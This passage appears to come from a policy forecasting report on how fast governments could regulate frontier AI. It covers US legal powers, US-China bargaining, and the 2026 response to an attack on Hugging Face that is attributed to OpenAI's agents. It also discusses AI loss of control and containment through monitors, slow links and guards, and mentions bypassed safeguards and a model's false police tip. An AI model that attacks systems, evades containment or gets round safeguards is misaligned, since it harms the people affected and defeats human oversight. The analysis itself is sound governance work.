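The federal government is also trying to stop some of these laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a process to identify state AI laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Department of Justice created a task force solely to fight them in court, according to the Wilson Center. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them. A court could therefore suspend a state law just before its duties begin, or Congress could replace it with a weaker national standard.

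### What Washington could do without a new law

LawAI, a legal research group, examined whether existing laws would let the US government track and license advanced AI. Its memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concludes that they wouldn't allow a full licensing system, though several would cover parts of one.

| Existing power | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
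| Defense Production Act: gathering information | Make developers report training runs and test results | Gives no power to stop a run |
| Defense Production Act: allocating resources | Direct scarce chips to approved developers | Unused since the end of the Cold War |
| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Protect labs from antitrust suits if they agree on standards or a pause | Companies can refuse |
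| Export controls | Require a licence to send chips or models abroad | Generally don't cover published open-source software |

Executive action is the fastest way to make a rule on AI, but the next president can undo it just as quickly. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report on their largest models, and companies were doing so within about three months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

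According to the Wilson Center, the US administration used existing export law in June 2026 to temporarily restrict non-US persons' access to an Anthropic model, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. But the measure governed who could use a finished model, and it would be hard to justify using export law to stop an American company from training its next model for its own use at home.

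Allocating chips under the Defense Production Act comes closest to a real limit on AI development. LawAI thinks the government could in theory reserve chips for companies that met licensing conditions, but considers this unlikely. Federal agencies used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, but even then the Biden administration never invoked the allocation power. Congress must also periodically renew the act.

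Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises. Congress may now be more willing to legislate, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If Congress still passed a frontier AI law at the end of 2027, much faster than the EU managed, its duties would start between spring 2028 and mid-2029, assuming a delay after passage like those in the state laws. That would be too late or only just in time if companies automate AI research in 2027 or 2028.

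### Whether AI could speed up government

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect research to speed up far more than political decision-making, because AI could do most of the research while decision-makers would still need as long as before to understand a problem, argue about it and vote. If a hundred years of progress took ten, the 5.3 years between the AI Act's proposal and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers would cover more than fifty years of technological change at the old pace.

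MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept that officials would have the same AI to help them, and list tools for coordination and competent governance among its possible benefits. But they think some challenges will arrive before this help does, and some opportunities to act will close early, so governments can't leave every problem to future AI systems.

How much AI helps depends on which part of the process is slow. It can already draft legal text, summarise thousands of comments on a proposed rule, look for inconsistencies in companies' safety reports and help forecast a policy's effects. In a live test in 2025, the British government had an AI tool sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation and said the results were nearly identical to those of officials.

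Broader trials have been less impressive. British officials gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for three months in late 2024, and the users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. In a separate trial at the Department for Business and Trade, evaluators found no robust evidence that such savings made the department more productive. Both trials used models that are now two years old, so they are weak evidence of what today's systems could do. But they suggest that individual officials can save time without their institution getting faster.

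If AI speeds up only part of the work of making a law, the rest limits how much time it can save. Suppose a law takes five years, and a third of that time goes to work AI could do, such as drafting and analysis. (The one-third is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real share.) If AI did that work ten times as fast, the law would still take three and a half years. Even if the work took no time, the law would take more than three years. Two of the AI Act's 5.3 years were a waiting period that legislators chose, and they could have chosen a shorter one without AI.

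There are similar limits to how much AI can speed up litigation. AI can write a brief in minutes, but courts give each side time to respond, and companies will also have AI to write their objections. The European Commission fined Intel for anticompetitive conduct in 2009 and finally lost the case in 2024. AI might have saved some of those fifteen years, but appeals and rehearings caused most of the delay.

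Consent is probably the hardest part to speed up. In an encouraging 2024 experiment, Google DeepMind researchers had an AI system mediate between members of small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. The more than 5,000 participants preferred the AI's statements of common ground to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups ended up less divided. But they had nothing to lose by agreeing. A government that accepts limits on its AI industry gives up money and perhaps military power, and its voters may reject a deal that an AI negotiated faster than they could follow.

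Governments can save time by preparing early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends finding safe ways to use AI in policymaking and writing emergency plans for extreme AI progress, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. A parliament could also debate and pass emergency powers now and specify what would trigger them.

The Commission is only starting on the first of these. In October 2026 an outside group advising it on its civil service recommended appointing AI officers by mid-2027 and running trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The group also warned that any efficiency gains would depend on changing how the administration works. On the shortest forecasts, AI companies would have automated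 their own research before those trials ended.

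## Whether the United States and China could agree in time

A regulator can bind only the companies under its government's jurisdiction. If the United States imposed a compute cap on its own labs, Chinese developers could continue without one, and the fear that they would is one of the main objections to an American cap. The two governments could remove that fear by accepting the same limits and checking each other's compliance.

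### The bargaining problem

Suppose each country can either race to superintelligence or hold back. As an illustration, winning the race scores 100, both holding back scores 70, losing scores 20, and a catastrophe that ruins both countries scores 0. If both race and are equally likely to win, each scores 60 on average. A 40% chance that racing ends in catastrophe lowers every expected score that involves racing by 40%. The table shows one country's expected score.

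| What the countries do | Even odds, no danger | Even odds, 40% danger | 90% odds of winning, no danger | 90% odds of winning, 40% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| It races alone | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Both race | 60 | 36 | 92 | 55 |
| It holds back alone | 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |

When racing is safe and the odds are even, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer the tie, worth 70 to each, to a race, worth 60. But a country can get 100 by racing if its rival holds back, and gets only 20 by holding back if its rival races, so each races regardless of what it expects the other to do. A deal would have to penalize cheating enough to remove the temptation.

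If leaders think that racing endangers their own country too, the temptation can disappear. At 40% danger, racing alone is worth 60, less than the tie, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because racing is then worth 36 and holding back only 12. Either outcome can last, and which one the countries reach depends on trust. On these scores, a country has to be about 71% sure that its rival is holding back, and inspections could provide that assurance.

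A country that expects to win is harder to persuade to accept a tie. With a 90% chance of winning a safe race, it expects 92 from racing and would reject a tie worth 70. At 40% danger it would prefer the tie, but only if it were at least 81% sure that its rival would keep to the agreement. The rival, with a 10% chance of winning, would need to be only 32% sure of the same. The country that is behind therefore has the most to gain from an enforced tie.

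Different scores would move all of these thresholds. With the scores used here, a government is no longer tempted to race alone once the danger passes 30%, and one that cared less about winning would give up the race at a lower level of danger. The table also assumes that a lone racer faces as much danger as two rivals do, although it could slow down without losing the race.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the problem in more detail and gets similar results. A country that holds back alone exposes itself, both countries gain if both hold back, and they can still get stuck in a race that neither wants to leave first. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would slow down and need twelve months to catch up. Gan took the six and twelve months from the AI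 Futures Project, Kokotajlo's own group, and derived the 81% from them, so the example is not independent support for Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress.

Gan also found that two domestic rules, when the leader adopted them alone, made its own AI safer but raised the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world. One rule set a monthly ceiling on risk, and the other made labs wait before using new models for research. Both slow the leader late in development, which lets the follower catch up when AI is already very capable. The second rule resembles the waiting period in Amodei's proposals for American law, so such a period may work better as part of a deal with China.

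### Where diplomacy stands

In November 2024, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement appeared in both governments' written accounts of the meeting, but it included no way to check compliance. Both countries also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had said it wanted to leave such decisions to AI.

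Formal talks on AI under President Trump began in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses that term for all AI, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence.

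The incident channel still needs rules and staff. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. A government that learns about incidents from the press, as the European Commission sometimes has, couldn't warn anyone quickly.

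*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the channel can't remain a verbal promise. The account wants the United States and China to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly they must report them, what information they share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also wants them to agree on what counts as a major risk, which it says they must do before they can coordinate on anything more complicated.

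Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". This covers much more than the 2024 understanding, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. The public evidence for the agreement is therefore mainly Bessent's account.

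The next round of the dialogue was a separate meeting, due by the end of November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it on 24 November as still to come, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set it for the 27th. Both articles came out before the 27th, so neither shows whether the meeting took place or what it produced. A forecaster can count the agreement to talk as progress, but shouldn't assume the talks had a result.

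Even a successful meeting would probably have produced modest results. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't mention inspections or limits on development.

### What each government has said about limits

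Trump has said different things about AI regulation within days. VOA reports that at the summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and announced unspecified "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. These statements are compatible if he means light rules agreed between the two governments. But he ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and investors might well expect a long cap on AI research to do that.

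In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This sounds more favourable to governance than Trump's remarks, but a government could endorse human control without accepting any limit on how capable its AI becomes. Beijing also dismissed Amodei's plan for slowing down as a Cold War playbook.

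None of these statements commits either country to a cap on capability or compute, or to letting the other's inspectors into its data centres.

### Obstacles to a deal

The United States is ahead and wants to stay there. Frudd reports that Bessent, asked how the United States could cooperate with China and still win the race, answered that "we must stay ahead", and that Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this is in the third column of the table, where racing beats a tie. China may not want to stop either. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. He also thinks September's limited results may be near the most the relationship can produce.

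How much the United States would give up depends on how long its lead would last anyway. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published the 23 recommendations by Fist and colleagues, puts the lead at about eight months and calls it fragile because China could erase much of it by stealing a model. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability may also be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of America's compute, roughly what IFP thinks China has, could train an equally capable model about a year later.

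IFP wants to lengthen the American lead before negotiating. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, could in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. This would give the United States more leverage and more time to manage risks. A longer lead might also make China more interested in a tie, as the table suggests, but it could make the United States less interested. The controls also cause conflict. The United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

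Inspections are a second obstacle. According to Gan's summary of their work, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors have to see enough to rule out cheating, but what they see may help the other side plan an attack. If ruling out cheating takes more access than a country can safely give, the two sides can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

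AI could make this problem worse, since the same data centre may do both commercial and military work, and a spy among the inspectors might copy a leading AI model. The devices described earlier, which would confirm what chips are doing without revealing the data, would reduce these risks if they could withstand attack by a determined state. Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the loss of security, so it probably makes cooperation look easier than it would be.

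Governments also change, and relations between the two countries currently depend a lot on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump leaves office in January 2029. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

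Still, that treaty lasted three decades, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and its inspections ran for 13 years under four American presidents. The idea of human control over weapons has also survived one change of president. Biden agreed to it for nuclear weapons, and Trump, according to Bessent, agreed to it for military decisions generally. A new government could even help. After the Shenzhen summit, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to make pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence a top priority.

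Commercial pressure works against a deal because AI companies, their investors and their chip suppliers all expect to profit from growth. American chipmakers also want to sell to China, which makes it harder for Washington to offer or withhold chips in a bargain. However, a deal could limit research without limiting sales. IFP proposes that if automated research passes a danger threshold, companies should shift staff and compute from the riskiest work to safety research or to serving customers. It reports that leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to run existing ones commercially, so they have a lot of compute to shift. Companies would lose less under such a rule than under a shutdown, and less still if their foreign competitors had to follow it too.

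Disagreement about the danger may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Of the experts quoted earlier, Turner puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. According to the table, a country in an even race would still be tempted to race alone if the danger were 25%, but not if it were 50%. Neither expert was estimating the danger of a race specifically, but the comparison shows that a country's decision to race can depend on a probability nobody can measure.

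A government's willingness to hold back also depends on whose AI it fears. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. If the danger comes from the rival's AI, racing is a way to reduce it. Holding back is attractive only to a government that believes its own AI could get out of control. The attacks by OpenAI's agents this year were evidence for that belief, but Washington hasn't concluded that it should slow down its own companies.

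The two governments could partly avoid this problem with a conditional agreement. They would decide now which developments would show that the danger was serious, and what each country would do if one occurred. IFP thinks that concrete thresholds might let people with different expectations compromise, because those who doubt the danger would expect the limits never to apply. The governments would still have to agree on what to measure, and they might respond too late if AI improved very quickly after crossing a threshold.

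The best reason for optimism is that so few governments have to agree. Gan cites older research that found that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, so a deal between them would cover about nine-tenths of it. No bloc of other countries could delay it the way the pathogen dispute has delayed the Pandemic Agreement. But either government could prevent a deal, and the INF talks were stuck for years with only two parties.

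### What other countries could add

Other governments could help most with verifying a deal. American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of compute in third countries, so an agreement that left out those countries would have a large gap. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips that its developer accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Inspectors would need permission to visit data centres in countries like Thailand, and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could help track new supplies.

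They could also provide inspectors whom both sides might trust more than each other's. A network of national AI institutes has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. IFP suggests that this network collaborate with China's equivalent on common risk guidelines and verification techniques. Nicolas Miailhe, who organises unofficial diplomacy on AI safety, argues in The Korea Times that middle powers should go further and pool their money, computing and experts, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN. They would then have a better claim to take part in verification.

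In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can bind a country. China also wants a World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. China has presented it largely as a way to coordinate rules and share AI's benefits with developing countries. The United States is unlikely to join it while Trump is president, given his hostility to global regulation.

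Miailhe thinks such forums can be useful without producing binding rules. He points to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but gave governments common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Two years later, governments used that framework to adopt the Montreal Protocol. Talks on AI could do the same preparatory work.

A wider group would take longer to agree, though. If the United States and China waited for a global organisation, they would lose speed, the main advantage of a two-party deal. They could begin with limits on their own developers and bring in the countries that host data centres when inspectors were ready to visit those sites.

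### Preparing inspections before there is a deal

IFP recommends using the existing dialogue to prepare for a deal that neither government has decided to make. The two countries would start by developing compatible guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. A modest precedent is the set of voluntary safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The countries would also begin to discuss which verification technologies to use, and whether to check each other or have a third party do it.

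Each country would develop its own equipment, and its engineers would learn from the talks what the other side might accept. In the United States, IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, test hardware and a fully verifiable data centre, with prizes for people who solve particular problems. Much of this would be useful even without a deal, for example to stop smuggling or to check that a customer abroad is using chips as agreed.

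IFP acknowledges that foreign governments may distrust equipment that the American government helped to develop, and that ideally they would take part in the work or at least be able to see it. It thinks starting quickly is probably more important than getting foreign support first. That may be right for early prototypes. But if Chinese engineers saw the designs only after a deal, they would need time to examine them and might demand changes, so the United States could lose much of the time it had saved. Showing them the designs early would reduce that risk but would also give them longer to look for ways to cheat.

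Preparation matters because a political breakthrough could come suddenly. In the INF talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed within a year of the Soviets accepting on-site inspection, and inspectors started work about seven months after the signing. If Washington and Beijing accepted inspections of data centres in mid-2027 and moved at the same pace, they would sign by mid-2028 and inspections would begin around the start of 2029, as a new American president took office. Inspectors could count chips and confirm shutdowns, but they would have equipment for checking computations only if engineers had begun building it well before the signing.

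## Whether a serious accident would speed up agreement

Neither the United States nor China has offered to accept binding limits on its AI developers. Many optimistic forecasts assume that a frightening accident would change this. In September 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it might take a "massive, Chernobyl-scale disaster" to make governments act, Gulf News reported. That year's accidents, starting with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, were much smaller, but they are a partial test of the idea.

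### How a crisis could produce rules

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of the argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. They think the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that better summits won't change this. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. They don't want a crisis, and they call preparing for one a second-best approach.

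A serious accident could speed up agreement in roughly the following way. The accident gets attention that expert warnings didn't. Investigators establish what went wrong and who was to blame, so officials know what to regulate. Someone already has a proposal that addresses the problem. For a short time, companies and politicians who would normally block the proposal find it risky to object, and officials can use emergency powers to bypass them. Then public attention fades and the opposition recovers.

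Judging by the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, the severity of a crisis is a poor guide to what governments will agree to afterwards. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the response to the financial crisis succeeded because all the major economies were suffering, the cause was well understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. COVID-19 did far more harm, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths, but governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything.

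After Chernobyl, governments agreed on emergency cooperation much faster than on reactor safety. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later governments adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping each other after it. Diplomats could build on guidelines the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Neither convention restricted how anyone built or ran a reactor. Governments didn't adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. If an AI accident had similar results, governments might agree within months to warn each other but still take years to agree on limits.

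In *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) thinks even the Chatham House argument is too optimistic. He puts the chance of some AI disaster at over 90% but doubts that one disaster would be enough to bring about agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, even though only a few governments had nuclear weapons and they all feared mutual destruction. Competing companies control AI, no similar fear restrains the United States and China, and the first disaster won't hurt every country equally.

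Hiroshima is an imperfect comparison because a government used that bomb deliberately, whereas AI that escapes its developer's control also threatens the developer. The bombing did lead the United States to present the Baruch Plan within a year. Garton Ash's point about unequal harm is stronger, and Wilkinson and colleagues largely share it. They expect durable rules mainly from a crisis that hurts all the major powers about equally.

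### What happened after the attack on Hugging Face

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. The table counts days from 11 July and shows how far each response got through the four stages of workable governance: signature, entry into force, checks on compliance, and enforcement.

| Date | Response | Days since 11 July | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 | None |
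| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | 10 | None |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 12 | None, only a bill |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training its latest models | 38 | None, one company acting alone |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | About 60 | None |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | 80 | Signature, but not legally binding |
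| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms that it is investigating AI companies | 81 | Possible enforcement of an older law |
| 14 October | The FTC sends subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 95 | Possible enforcement of an older law |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories set dates for carrying it out | 145 | Still only signature |
| 31 December | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | 173 | Some checks, if companies meet it |
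| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum internal standards and a first board review | 204 | Some checks, if companies meet it |

Voluntary steps came within weeks. The most important is the one-page accord described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. But the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common way of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also leaves open whether the promises should become law, going no further than "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry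 Leaders*, 2026).

The companies still had much of this to do when they met officials on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they all meet that deadline, some outside checking will be in place less than six months after the attack. That would be quick, but each company will choose its own auditor, and the accord doesn't cover Chinese developers.

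Binding rules have been much slower. By early December Congress hadn't passed a law in response, and there was no clear consensus on what one should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Officials who used legal powers against the companies relied on existing laws. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under similar laws in mid-October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. In November, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents, two years after the AI Act entered into force. This fits the Chatham House argument that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create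 new ones.

The Kill Switch Act could still become an exception. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. The department would then have 90 days to write the rules, so if Trump signed the bill at the start of January, they would be due in early April 2027, about nine months after the attack. Trump has spent the autumn encouraging the industry to police itself, so he may not sign it.

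It is also hard to tell how much of the response the attack caused. In June, before the attack, Trump had already ordered a voluntary system for reviewing new models. In September, three senators were working on a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone. There were also other accidents, including a false tip about a homicide that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in October. The table therefore shows the effect of several months of bad news, and a single accident might have achieved less.

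Attention to AI remains high. In one November exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined two issues, though, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about rogue AI.

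Political attention to AI has failed to produce legislation before. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, Senate leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed-door forums on it. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) recounts that several AI bills with bipartisan support still failed.

### Whether a worse accident would do more

The July attack was a break-in at one company, with no reported deaths, so governments might react very differently to a long blackout or an engineered epidemic. Garton Ash quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, as expecting an event that seriously affects critical infrastructure, probably within four to six months, or by about February 2027 counting from the date of the column.

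A worse accident would surely get more attention, but the other Chatham House conditions would matter too. In July the cause was clear because OpenAI admitted it. But China lost nothing, so the harm wasn't shared, and no American regulator had clear authority over a company's internal tests. An AI failure that froze American and Chinese banks on the same day would meet more of the conditions than a deadlier accident in one country.

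After a serious accident, governments would probably write rules to prevent a repeat of it. If AI caused a banking failure, for example, they might restrict its use in finance but not the development of superintelligence. The accident most likely to make them limit development is a loss of control over a very capable system, and people might not recover from it.

An accident also can't do much to shorten the time engineers need. If work on tamper-proof devices began only after an accident in mid-2027, the devices would be ready between mid-2029 and mid-2032, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate. That would be true even if the United States and China signed a deal within five months of the accident, as fast as governments adopted the first Chernobyl conventions.

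### How an accident could delay agreement

The United States and China might blame each other for an accident. Cyberattacks are often hard to trace, and the United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, a 2017 attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. If the United States suspected that a Chinese model had caused a disaster, Bessent's case for staying ahead would look stronger, and the country might speed up its AI development. China could react the same way if it suspected an American model.

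Those responsible might also keep the accident secret. The Soviet Union admitted to the Chernobyl accident only after monitors in Sweden detected the fallout. An AI system that escaped control inside a company or a military laboratory might leave no such trace abroad, and its owner would have commercial and security reasons to say nothing. The US–China incident channel is meant to help with this, but it depends on each government's willingness to report.

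On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. An official wouldn't name the companies, and it is unclear what they found (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Secrecy is sometimes justified, because publishing the details could help attackers. But without the details other governments can't judge how serious the danger is, which makes it harder to agree on a response.

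Legislators in a hurry can also write rules that miss the problem. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not apply to the accident that prompted it. Congress can fix the wording, but if it passed the bill unchanged, politicians might think they had dealt with the problem and lose interest in a better law.

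### What governments could prepare

Officials can avoid some of these mistakes by drafting rules before they need them. The United States had a full draft of a Montreal Protocol amendment covering HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate, years before governments were ready to adopt one at Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing similar drafts for AI in separate parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis. They also want governments to agree in advance on which events would trigger emergency powers, and to give national AI institutes a formal role in responding.

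A little of this has begun. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to quickly assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But neither the American nor the Chinese government has adopted MIRI's draft treaty as a negotiating text or shown any public sign of drafting its own. If an accident made both leaders willing to sign within weeks, their diplomats would have to spend the first months deciding what the agreement should cover, while the companies and officials who oppose limits regained their influence.

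## Two detailed plans and what they assume

If a crisis made the United States and China willing to sign an agreement, their diplomats could draw on two unusually detailed proposals. The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes, year by year, how a deal might delay superintelligence until 2040. MIRI has drafted an agreement that would halt development.

Neither plan is a forecast. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and in July Plan A's authors gave it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports a range of 3–15% across five of the authors as of October. The two ranges may not estimate quite the same thing, but Plan A is unlikely under both.

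### Plan A year by year

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their chips, admit inspectors and pause new training |
| 2030 | Development restarts under shared rules |
| 2030–2035 | AI becomes more capable, up to the level of top human experts |
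| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable |
| 2035–2040 | Expert-level AI systems work on alignment |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits and developers move on to superintelligence |

Most of the diplomacy happens in 2029. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their big purchases and sales, analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each side's inspectors visit the other's sites. Customers keep using existing models while engineers fit the data centres with devices that confirm nobody is training a new one. By December, most of the world has joined, and each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

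None of the eight agreements in the earlier table moved that fast. Even the INF Treaty took more than a year to get from the Soviet acceptance of inspections to the first visit. Kokotajlo, however, has wartime cooperation in mind rather than a conventional treaty. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he compares Plan A to the way American and Soviet officials ran their war effort together in the 1940s, with hundreds of people on each side in constant contact and settling details as they went. That could save the time diplomats spend perfecting a text. But the United States and the Soviet Union were already at war with Germany, and neither Washington nor Beijing yet treats uncontrolled AI as a comparable enemy.

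From 2030 the countries follow four principles. They slow down whenever safety requires it, make companies publish nearly all their AI research (customers' conversations stay private), let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would cap AI capability and raise the cap together, at the same rate.

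The pause in 2035 doesn't depend on the AI systems being aligned. Operators keep them in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them, and guards search people for storage devices on the way in and out. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, so development stops at the level of top experts. Millions or billions of these systems then spend several years on alignment research.

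The last date in the schedule, the move to superintelligence soon after 2040, is the least firm. Alexander writes that the scenario makes the move then for "narrative flow", and that if aligned AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

### The three estimates behind the schedule

The most quoted number, that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, comes from Alexander's introduction. Hamamoto checked it against the scenario, in which investigators can't trace about 1% of sales to a final location. They later find half of those chips with the help of satellite images, and governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reveals the rest. One of Plan A's supplements estimates that if China spent a year preparing, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% left untraced in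 Alexander's figure is slightly above the top of that range.

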